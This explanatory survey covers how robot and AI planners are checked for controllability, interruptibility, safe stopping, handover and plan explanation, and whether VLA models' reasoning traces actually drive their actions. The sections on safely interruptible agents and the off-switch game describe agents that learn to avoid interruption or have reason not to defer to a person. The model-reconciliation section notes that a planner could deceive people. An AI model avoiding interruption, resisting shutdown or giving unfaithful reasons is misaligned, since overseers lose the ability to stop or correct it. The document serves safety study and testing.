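Bhargava and Williams (2019), in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*, set out three kinds of controllability for these networks. They differ in what the robot knows when it makes its decisions:

- Under strong controllability, one fixed timetable works for every possible set of durations.
- Under dynamic controllability, the robot can choose each time as it goes along, using only what has already happened, and still always meet the limits.
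- Under weak controllability, a suitable timetable exists for every set of durations, but the robot may need to know them all in advance.

A strongly controllable schedule is also dynamically controllable, and a dynamically controllable one is also weakly controllable.

The handover isn't strongly controllable because no single handover time works for every possible arrival time. If the nurse arrives at minute 5, the robot must hand over the tray by minute 7, but if she arrives at minute 10, it can't hand it over before minute 10. The handover is dynamically controllable, though, because the robot can wait until it sees her and then hand over the tray.

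Now suppose the tray has to be in place 1 to 2 minutes before she arrives, so that she doesn't wait and the tablets aren't unattended for long. If the robot puts the tray down at minute $p$, then $1 \le n - p \le 2$ must hold. For an arrival at minute 5, $p$ must be between 3 and 4, and for an arrival at minute 10, between 8 and 9. If the robot were given the arrival time in advance, it could always choose a suitable $p$, so the schedule is weakly controllable.

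The robot's plan is not dynamically controllable. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* (2015), which uses the same kind of network, requires a dynamic strategy to make the same decision in any two situations that have looked identical so far. Whether the nurse will arrive at minute 5 or minute 10, she hasn't arrived by minute 4, so the robot must either put the tray down in both cases or wait in both. Putting it down is too early for a minute-10 arrival, and waiting is too late for a minute-5 arrival.

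| Requirement | Weak | Dynamic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over tray 0–2 minutes after arrival | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tray in place 1–2 minutes before arrival | Yes | No | No |
| Tray in place 1–6 minutes before arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows one way to repair the schedule. If the hospital lets a tray stand unattended for up to six minutes, the robot can always put it down at minute 4. Another way is to give the robot more information. If the nurse sends a message exactly three minutes before she arrives, the robot can put the tray down a minute and a half after the message. This still works if her remaining walk varies by up to a minute, the width of the permitted window.

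Strong controllability is quick to check. Checking dynamic controllability takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of events. For a hundred events, that is about a million basic steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. Weak controllability is a weaker guarantee but harder to check, and no known method is fast for every network. Bhargava and Williams also studied networks with conditions ("if the order is urgent") and alternatives ("before lunch or after it"). They proved that checking any of the three kinds of controllability in these networks takes memory that grows only polynomially with network size, though the time needed may still be enormous.

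Factories can use the same check. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) describes a method that converts a production schedule into a temporal network and tests it for dynamic controllability before work starts. A schedule that passes will meet every hard deadline, as long as each task's duration stays within its stated limits. If the schedule fails, the method adjusts it and tests again.

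That proviso matters in a hospital, because an emergency could delay the nurse for 25 minutes. The guarantee would then no longer apply, and someone would need to tell the robot what to do with the tray. Whether a schedule is dynamically controllable is therefore independent of how much control an operator has over the robot.

### Does an agent have reason to accept an interruption?

Interruptibility covers pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing actions that are already under way. For example, if a hospital robot is paused while delivering a tray, it later continues from the same step, but if it is stopped, it needs a new order. Redirecting changes the robot's goal, perhaps to another ward, without sending it back to its dock first. Reversing undoes what the robot has done, for example by returning the tray to the pharmacy.

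An agent that learns from rewards also learns from its interruptions, and this can distort its behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the trip outside, the average reward for outdoor work falls from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore has more reason to sort boxes, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

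Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When the operator interrupts the agent, it follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

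$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new situation, $\gamma$ a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and $a_{\text{next}}$ the action the agent actually takes next. If a person halts the robot outside, Sarsa uses the value of halting, which lowers its estimate for going out. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is carrying a box, even though the robot didn't do it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

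Their key assumptions are that the reward correctly describes the task and that the agent can keep trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions would prevent this, so in the proof the agent carries on after a share of button presses that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule the proof allows, that share could still be 7% after a million steps. This would be unacceptable near patients, so a team using this method would have to train the agent in simulation and make the real robot's stop button work every time.

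The theorem concerns agents that learn as they work. A language-model planner whose parameters stay fixed doesn't learn from a nurse's interruptions. But it could learn the same distortion if its supplier retrained it on past deliveries and counted every interrupted one as a failure.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent that isn't learning from rewards but deciding whether to wait for a person's approval. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. Let $U$ be the value to her of the action that it proposes. The robot can act at once, which is worth $U$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. If she allows exactly those actions that benefit her, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options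 is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the robot's uncertainty. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could either help or harm her.

Suppose the hospital robot is deciding whether to leave a tray on a bedside table. It assigns an 80% chance that this is worth 10, because the patient wants her tablets nearby, and a 20% chance that it is worth −30, because she is confused and might take too many. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ on average. Waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, because the nurse would block the harmful cases, so the robot gains 6 by waiting.

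If the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth $8 - 14e$, so the robot should still wait unless she is wrong more than 43% of the time. But if the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, any chance of a mistake would make waiting worse than acting. Whether the robot should wait therefore depends on both how uncertain it is about what the person wants and how good her decisions are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

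The original game also assumes that the person has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that the agent may then have reason not to wait, even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, a nurse might reasonably but wrongly stop a delivery to Ward 4 because she doesn't know that the patient moved there five minutes ago. Showing her the reason for the new destination would prevent this mistake, so ISO/IEC's requirement that a system show its state to the operator also has a basis in theory.

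*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of objectives that is sufficient to make an agent accept correction in an adapted version of the same game. Its formal definitions cover truthfulness and reversible actions, among other things. It also defines an off switch as working if the agent ends up off whenever it waits and the person chooses "off". A tester can check this on a real robot, one situation at a time.

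These results all concern mathematical models, so they don't show how often a real planner would accept an interruption. For a plain stop, engineers can avoid relying on the planner by connecting the button to the motors through a circuit that bypasses it. The theory is more relevant to redirecting and reversing, because the planner has to take part in both.

### From "stop" to standstill

The simplest test of control counts the share of stop commands that the robot obeys. A tester should also measure how long each stop takes and how far the robot travels. For a robot moving at speed $v$, the total distance is

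$$d = v\,(t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{system}}) + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $t_{\text{person}}$ is the time until the person gives the command, $t_{\text{system}}$ is the time from the command until the brakes act, and the last term is the braking distance on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$.

The route a stop signal takes can affect stopping distance more than the brakes do. A machine moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 0.36 metres before braking begins if the signal bypasses the planner and takes 0.3 seconds, but 3.6 metres if the signal waits 3 seconds for the planner to finish its current computation.

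| Route of the stop signal | Before braking | Total on a dry floor ($\mu = 0.5$) | Total on a wet floor ($\mu = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses the planner, 0.3 s | 0.36 m | 0.51 m | 1.09 m |
| Waits for the planner, 3 s | 3.6 m | 3.75 m | 4.33 m |

These totals leave out the person's reaction time, which may be the longest part. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) timed 33 people as they watched a robot and said "stop" when it made a mistake. In one task, they took an average of 5.5 seconds from the start of the faulty action, or 4.7 seconds when the robot had screen eyes that mirrored what it was attending to. The slowest person took almost 13 seconds. At 1.2 metres per second, a robot would travel more than 5.5 metres in 4.7 seconds.

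The experiment probably overstates the delay for an obvious danger, because the clock started before the robot visibly moved and the participants had to work out that it was doing the wrong thing. A nurse who sees a robot rolling towards a patient needs less thought. Still, a stop button can't help when a danger develops faster than a person can notice it, so the robot also needs sensors or software that can trigger a stop.

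### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Engineers distinguish three ways for a machine to stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, calls them stop categories.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Result for a robot holding a tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Arm may sag or drop the tray unless it has brakes |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts the power | Can lower the tray before the power goes |
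| 2 | Brakes under power and leaves the power on | Holds the tray still, as long as the motors keep working |

Category 0 is the simplest because it needs little more than a switch. It suits a conveyor belt or a slow wheeled robot. But a walking robot uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, and the person who pressed the button may well be standing next to it. A toppling 60-kilogram humanoid can release about as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres.

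Under category 1, the robot could kneel or sit down before the power goes off. This takes longer, and it relies on working motors and balance software, which may be what failed. Category 2 leaves the robot standing, but a later power failure would bring it down. IEC 60204-1 also accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A humanoid's designer therefore has to choose between an immediate fall and a controlled stop that might not work.

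Grippers involve a similar choice. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps its grip on a tray when the power fails, but also on a patient's finger if one is caught. A gripper that opens when the power fails frees the finger but drops the tray.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines legal powers to halt machines and AI systems, contrasts an escalator, which can simply stop, with a process plant, which has to be shut down in sequence. A robot carrying medicines can need either kind of stop, depending on what it is doing. Testers should therefore trigger the stop during every step of a plan and record where the robot, its arm and its load end up. For the six-step tray delivery, 20 stops per step make 120 tests.

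### Measured stops and false starts

Few tests on physical robots report the delay as well as the success rate. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) reports both for a voice interface to a robot arm on a wheelchair, whose users may be unable to press a button or push the arm away. A language model interprets requests such as "bring the cup up so I can drink", and fixed rules check each request before the arm moves. When a user says "stop", a detector on the device sends the command straight to the software that moves the arm, without using the language model or the network.

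The arm halted on all 20 spoken stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last movement of a joint. It was less reliable at deliveries, completing 16 of 20. But 20 trials are few, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest stops took, which are the most dangerous. Members of the laboratory gave the commands, and the results might differ for someone with slurred speech or with a television on in the background.

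*VITA-E* (2025) tested a robot that can listen, speak and act at the same time. It made all 30 emergency stops but switched to a new task on only 28 of 30 attempts. In the two failures, the model mistook the new instruction for conversation and replied without changing what it was doing. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible that switching is harder, because the robot must first understand the new task, while stopping requires little understanding. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, which gives a rough idea of how long a command could take if it had to pass through such a model.

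A robot also has to stay stopped until the user tells it to resume. Otherwise, it might start moving again while a nurse is still picking up tablets in front of it. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), the word "STOP" halts a robot arm until the user says "OKAY". In tests with three participants, the system detected both words in every trial.

Control also includes keeping a robot still when nobody has asked it to do anything. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six vision-language-action models an empty instruction, and they completed a task anyway in 2.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the model. An interlock that holds the robot still whenever the instruction is empty stops all of these false starts, but it doesn't help when the instruction contains words that nobody meant as a command, such as part of a conversation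 between two nurses. Xiao and Cossovich's interface requires a wake phrase first and uses the language model to filter out remarks made to a caregiver. It handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly, including ambiguous ones and some that weren't meant for the robot.

### Software that intervenes

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a software layer that monitors a robot and can pause it, stop it, return it to a safe state or hand the decision to a person. The layer is separate from the planner, so engineers can test and change it independently. Each experiment used a simulated arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 trials per method. In one experiment, an action that was allowed at the start became unsafe partway through, for instance because a person came too close or the arm used too much force.

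| Method | Violations detected during the action | Robot carried on unsafely | Recovered from failures | Returned to a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 100% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Two checks before the action | 0% | 100% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Checks built into each skill | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% | 41.1% |
| Separate monitoring layer | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% | 53.3% |

The two checks made beforehand blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same share as the monitoring layer. But they couldn't account for later changes in conditions, such as the patient with the walking frame stepping out from behind the door.

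The monitoring layer is a clear improvement, but a robot that carries on unsafely after more than a fifth of violations still needs an independent stop. The percentages also depend on the mix of violations. Qin's team tested six types in equal numbers, but in a hospital, people might often come too close to the robot while excessive force might be rare. The team has not yet tested the layer on a real robot, where noisy sensors could make it miss more violations or stop the robot for no reason.

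### Handing over, resuming and undoing

A handover test has to check both the side giving up control and the side taking it. NHTSA's list of hazards for lane centring includes giving the driver too little time to take over, failing to disengage when asked, and leaving the driver confused about who is in control. Its analysts also considered a moment when neither the driver nor the car is steering. For the hospital robot, a tester could order 100 handovers to a remote engineer and count those in which nobody, or more than one person, had control at some point.

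For handovers to a fallback system, Shinde and colleagues propose recording how soon the fallback starts, how often it succeeds, and whether the vehicle stops in a suitable place. They sort the results into four classes, from T0 for a seamless handover to T3 for no workable fallback. A supplier must base its claim to a class on the lower end of a confidence interval, not on an average, so 20 successes in 20 attempts would count as about 84%. The claim must also state the type of fault and the operating conditions.

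They also compare the class expected from the design with the class supported by the tests. Suppose the hospital robot's design qualifies for T1 because the robot can pull into an alcove when its planner fails. If beds fill the alcoves at visiting time, the robot has to stop in the middle of the corridor, and the tests support only T2. When the gap is one class, the supplier must qualify the claim, run more tests or restrict the conditions, for example by keeping the robot out of that corridor at visiting time. When the gap is two or more classes, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the design or the conditions change.

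After an interruption, the robot may have to resume its original task. A nurse could send it to fetch a blood sample and expect it to deliver the tray afterwards. By then the robot will be elsewhere, its hand may be full, and the ward door may have closed again, so the rest of the old plan might not be feasible. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) proposes a test in which a navigating robot has to carry out an inserted task and then resume its original one. It notes that existing navigation benchmarks don't systematically evaluate this.

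Undoing actions is the hardest kind of control to provide on a robot. In Qin's simulation, the monitoring layer recovered from 90.7% of failures, but only 53.3% of its attempts to return to a safe state succeeded. Each attempt requires new physical actions, which can also fail. In the tray delivery, the robot can drive back and close the ward door. It can also pick up the tray, but that doesn't undo the delivery if a patient has already taken the tablets. A tester should therefore report a separate success rate for undoing each step, and the hospital could require a nurse's approval before any step that the robot can't undo.

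## What counts as an explanation of a plan?

An explanation of a plan answers someone's question about it, so different questions need different explanations. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people ask about a planner's behaviour. A nurse could ask all six about the hospital robot.

| Question | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this step? | Why did it open the ward door? | A later step that needs the open door |
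| Why not another step? | Why didn't it take the lift? | What would go wrong, or be no better, with the lift |
| Why is this plan better? | Why is the ramp quicker than the lift? | A comparison of both plans on time |
| Why can't it be done? | Why can't it deliver to Ward 5? | A precondition that doesn't hold, or a proof that no plan exists |
| Why replan now? | Why has it turned round? | A fact that the plan relied on and that has changed |
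| Why not replan now? | Why is it carrying on when it's late? | The reason the old plan still works |

Someone who asks "why this step?" often means that they would have done something else. Researchers call an explanation contrastive if it compares the plan with the alternative the questioner has in mind. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls this alternative a "foil", which may be a complete plan or any plan that includes a certain action.

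Many true statements about a planner don't explain its plan. Fox and colleagues reject a plain-language account of the algorithm's steps as an explanation. They also reject "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of nearly every step. The questioner wants information that she believes the planner has and she lacks. In NIST's terms, she needs interpretability (why) as well as explainability (how). For example, an engineer can describe how the planner searches through possible routes, but the nurse still needs to know that the lift is broken.

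People also ask why an agent acted when it did and not earlier or later, a question included in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020). In an example from Fox and colleagues, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step looked pointless at the time, but it prepared the network for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to rearrange anything.

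### Planning again with the alternative

A symbolic planner can answer "why not action B?" by following the original plan up to the point in question, applying B, planning again from there, and comparing the new plan with the original. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as an extra constraint. If a user asks "why not the lift?", the planner looks for the best plan that uses the lift.

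Fox and colleagues demonstrate the method on a planning problem with two planetary rovers. In the original plan, Rover 0 samples a rock and the mission takes 53 time units. To explain why Rover 1 didn't take the sample, they removed Rover 0's sampling action and ran the planner again. The new plan took 63 units, so their answer was that using Rover 1 is slower.

This answer is correct but not very satisfying, because Rover 1 does all the work in the new plan. When the researchers required Rover 0 to do something, the planner added a drive that achieved nothing. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the mission's goals without sampling the rock, the planner found no plan. The reasons were in the problem description. Rover 0 could not reach the site of the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carried the right camera. Planning again can therefore show that an alternative is worse without showing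 why.

The planner may also produce a new plan that doesn't answer the question. If a nurse asks why the robot didn't go through the east corridor, the robot in the new plan might enter that corridor, turn round and continue as before. Forbidding the robot to return to the point where it left the old plan prevents this, but it could still rejoin the old route a few steps later. In that case the planner can at least report how much longer the detour takes.

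An explanation also has to compare both plans on the measure the questioner cares about. If the planner minimises time, the nurse's alternative may turn out to be slower but safer. An accurate explanation would then say that the planner did not search for the safest plan.

"Why can't it be done?" is easy to answer when one precondition fails, for example because a door is locked. It is much harder to answer when every step is possible but no sequence of steps reaches the goal. Software can sometimes prove this by checking every situation the robot could reach, but Fox and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to turn such a search into a short argument. It may be more helpful to say what change would make the task possible, such as someone unlocking the door.

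Questions about replanning are easier to answer if the planner keeps a list of the facts its plan relies on. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that, while inspecting a site, observed at time 215 that two points on its route were not connected. The plan needed that connection at time 401, so the software could identify both the changed fact and the later step that would fail.

### Correcting a person's picture of the task

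Planning again answers the question using the robot's own description of the world, which the person may not share. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's picture of the task that makes the robot's plan look better to her. The most useful kind is the smallest set that makes the plan look like the best one. The paper calls this process model reconciliation.

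Suppose a nurse on the first floor orders a tray from the ground-floor pharmacy and sees the robot heading for the ramp at the far end of the building. The robot has received a notice that the main lift is out of service, and its rules bar it from the goods lift, but the nurse doesn't know either of these things.

| Route | Robot's picture | Nurse's picture | After she hears about the main lift | After she hears both facts |
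|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main lift | Impossible | 3 minutes | Impossible | Impossible |
| Goods lift | Impossible | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Impossible |
| Ramp | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |

If the robot reports only that the main lift is out of service, she will wonder why it didn't take the goods lift. If it also tells her the rule about the goods lift, she can see that the ramp is the best route. The robot may also have a newer map of the pharmacy than she does, but the explanation leaves this out because it doesn't affect the choice of route. A colleague who already knew the rule would only need to be told that the main lift is out of service.

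In symbols, let $\pi$ be the robot's plan, $M^H$ the person's model of the task, and $M^H_E$ the same model after a set of corrections $E$. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of the plan in a model $M$, which is infinite if the plan isn't feasible there. The explanation is the smallest $E$ for which

$$C(\pi, M^H_E) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', M^H_E),$$

where every correction in $E$ has to agree with the robot's own model. Without that last condition, the planner could pick whatever false statement made its plan look best. Chakraborti and colleagues note that dropping it would allow the planner to deceive people.

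The smallest explanation of a plan can become inadequate when the person learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, which must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. For someone who knows none of this, one fact is enough to explain why the robot tucks its arm: moving requires a tucked arm. But if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks incomplete, because she doesn't know that tucking does both. A longer explanation would also tell her at the start that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, so nothing she learned later about the robot's model could make the plan look wrong.

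A small explanation can leave out most of the differences between the two models. In tests on a rover problem with ten differences, correcting one or two was enough. In a delivery problem with five, the exact method needed four or all five. Finding the smallest set of corrections can be slow. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

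The method assumes that the planner knows what the person believes and that the person can plan as well as the planner. A real nurse may not think of the ramp even after the planner corrects her beliefs about the lifts. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up study, acknowledges that even with a good model of the user, it is hard to account for how she thinks and what she prefers to hear.

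### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

A robot can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by choosing an explicable plan, meaning one that people already expect. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook, measures explicability by the distance between the robot's plan and the plans that the observer expects. If a service passage is 20 seconds quicker than the main corridor but staff never see robots there, the robot can take the corridor and arrive 20 seconds later. The robot can't do this when the lift is out of service, because the plan that the nurse expects isn't feasible.

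Robotics researchers also distinguish legible from predictable behaviour. Behaviour is legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can work it out early, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can foresee what the robot will do. For example, if the corridor ends at Ward 3 on the left and Ward 4 on the right, a robot bound for Ward 3 is legible if it moves to the left-hand side straight away. This early move is less predictable, because somebody who knew the destination might have expected the robot to drive down the middle and turn at the end.

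None of these properties requires the robot to give a reason. A robot that makes the same odd detour every morning soon becomes predictable, even if nobody knows why it does so. Buyers should also check what a supplier means by "legible", because the Singapore group's principle of legibility concerns explanations rather than movement.

### Does the stated reason produce the action?

A symbolic planner's reasons come from the same facts and rules that produced its plan, but a language model may write a reasoning trace and then choose its action on some other basis. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. A trace can be functional without being faithful, for instance if writing any text at all improves the model's performance.

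One way to test faithfulness is to edit the trace and see whether the action changes to match. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models that write their reasoning before they output a path for a car. They deleted the text, rewrote its decision (such as "nudge left" in place of "nudge right"), or inserted the decision from another scene. Because any change of wording can move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

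$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d$ is the average distance in metres between the new path and the original one. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when the model's cameras went blank.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 2.37 m |
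| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was any text than on its content. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the content, and even its largest response was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

The team also checked whether each car's path matched its unedited reasoning. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's reasoning therefore described its path more accurately, even though AutoVLA responded least to changes in its stated decision. One possible reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's result may also be partly due to the scoring,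 which was based on the side where the path ended. A car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right, so it would be scored as going right.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a reasoning trace affected the driving, but not through its meaning. At low speed, ORION's driving agreed with its reasoning 96.5% of the time when the text called for acceleration. The researchers then took one of ORION's own traces that made the car brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the predicted path over the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

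In the same study, Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened its path, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it. The simulated streets were unlike the real roads it was trained on, which probably made it use the cameras less and exaggerated the influence of the text.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a faithful reasoning trace, one closely linked to the car's actions, explains those actions better but also lets mistakes in the trace affect the driving. When the researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 false text saying the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it had always stopped without that text. Even with the false text, it still stopped for a car that blocked the lane.

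### When a robot arm follows its own reasoning

Two experiments on the same robot-arm model, DeepThinkVLA, seem to contradict each other. The model writes a trace before each short burst of movement. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined traces in which the simulated robot stated that it would grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the arm may need several bursts to reach an object before grasping it, but this is a less plausible explanation for movement in the opposite direction.

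Karnik's team also replaced the traces in 100 episodes. The robot's success rate was 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment showed no benefit from accurate reasoning, though it could have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a different result by also changing the instruction. They replaced the object's name in the instruction, the trace or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 simulated episodes of ten tasks.

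| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, a correct trace recovered more than half of the lost success and helped on all ten tasks, so the content of the trace must have influenced the arm. The effect was smaller than the researchers had predicted. They expected success to be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below.

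The two results are compatible. Trinh's ten tasks all took place in the same scene, so the model could identify the task only from words. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the type of task revealed more about what to do, a wrong trace lowered success by only 3 to 6 points, a drop that could easily have gone undetected in Karnik's 100 episodes. Karnik's team also left the instruction correct, so the model didn't need the trace to find its goal.

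Faithfulness therefore depends on the situation as well as the model. In the hospital, the choice between Ward 3 and Ward 4 depends on the nurse's words, so the trace may well influence it. When to close the gripper depends on the camera image, and the trace may have no influence on that decision. Testers should check each kind of decision separately.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a test that doesn't require editing the model's reasoning text. The tester stops a robot model partway through its reasoning, makes it act, and measures how much the action differs from the one it would have taken after finishing. If the arm makes the same movement after two sentences as after seven, the last five had no effect on the movement. In the tests, the action differed little even when the model had written no reasoning at all, probably because its developers had built it from a model that acted without reasoning.

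### Measures of a good explanation

Fox and colleagues admit that there is no clear way to define a good explanation. Researchers use several measures, and each can miss a different kind of failure.

| Measure | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User rating | Asks people how clear or convincing the explanation is | A false reason that sounds right |
| Consistency | Checks that the scene, the reason and the action agree | A reason that had no influence on the action |
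| Editing the reason | Changes the trace and checks whether the action changes to match | Influences that the trace never mentions |
| Prediction | Asks people what the robot will do, with and without the explanation | A false reason that fits all the cases in the test |

People can rate a false explanation highly because they see only the scene, the text and the action. If a model writes its text and chooses its action separately but bases both on the same camera image, the two will usually agree, as ORION's text and driving did. Ratings can also improve while behaviour stays the same. When Karnik's team steered DeepThinkVLA towards better reasoning, a language-model judge rated 90% of its statements about what it was holding as correct, up from 69%, but its task success barely moved, from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes.

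The same method did improve Alpamayo-1.5's driving. Its reasoning was correct 90% of the time, up from 76%, and its collision rate on 300 difficult drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The rating was informative for this model because its actions responded to its reasoning, but a tester can't determine that from the rating alone.

Consistency checks are stricter than ratings of the text. Foutter and colleagues check five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the reason follows from the description, and whether the car's path fits the reason. They prove that a faithful trace, as they define it, passes all such checks, so a failed check is evidence that a trace is unfaithful. Passing is weaker evidence that a trace is faithful, because the model may still have made it up to fit its action.

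When the team rewarded a driving model for consistency during training, all five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The consistency-trained model's paths were about 4% less accurate. The team then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The consistency-trained model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in only about five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in about three (4.6%). These counts are too small to show a real difference between the models.

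Being able to predict what the robot will do is closest to what a nurse needs, because she has to work around it. A tester could give the explanation to half of a group of 40 nurses, then ask all of them which route the robot will take in ten new situations. If the nurses who got the explanation are right 80% of the time and the others 50%, the explanation raised accuracy by 30 percentage points.

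A test of an explanation has to include situations where the true reason and plausible false ones lead people to different predictions. Suppose a robot takes the ramp because the lift is out of service, but the explanation given is that patients were using the lift. People who believed either reason would expect the robot to take the ramp again in the same situation. The test has to have people predict what the robot will do when the lift is empty but still broken, and when it's working but full of patients. People who believed the false reason would get both answers wrong.

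Editing the robot's stated reason and asking a nurse to predict its actions from that reason are complementary tests. The edit shows whether the reason affects what the robot does, but not whether the nurse can use it. Her predictions test whether she can, although a reason that works in ten situations may fail in the eleventh.

### Verified behaviour without an explanation

If explanations are hard to trust, a hospital might do better to verify what the robot does than to ask why it does it. Doctors already prescribe some medicines based on trial results, even though researchers only partly understand how they work. A verified limit on the robot's behaviour also holds whether or not anyone finds its reasons convincing.

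Formal verification can give grounds for rejecting a neural network without explaining its choices. It checks whether any input within a stated range would make the network break a given rule. Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2024), in *Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents*, applied it to networks that steer an endoscope through simulated colons. Four rules, one for each direction, prohibited the instrument from touching the colon wall. Of 300 trained networks, only three provably met all four rules, even though the training had penalised contact with the wall.

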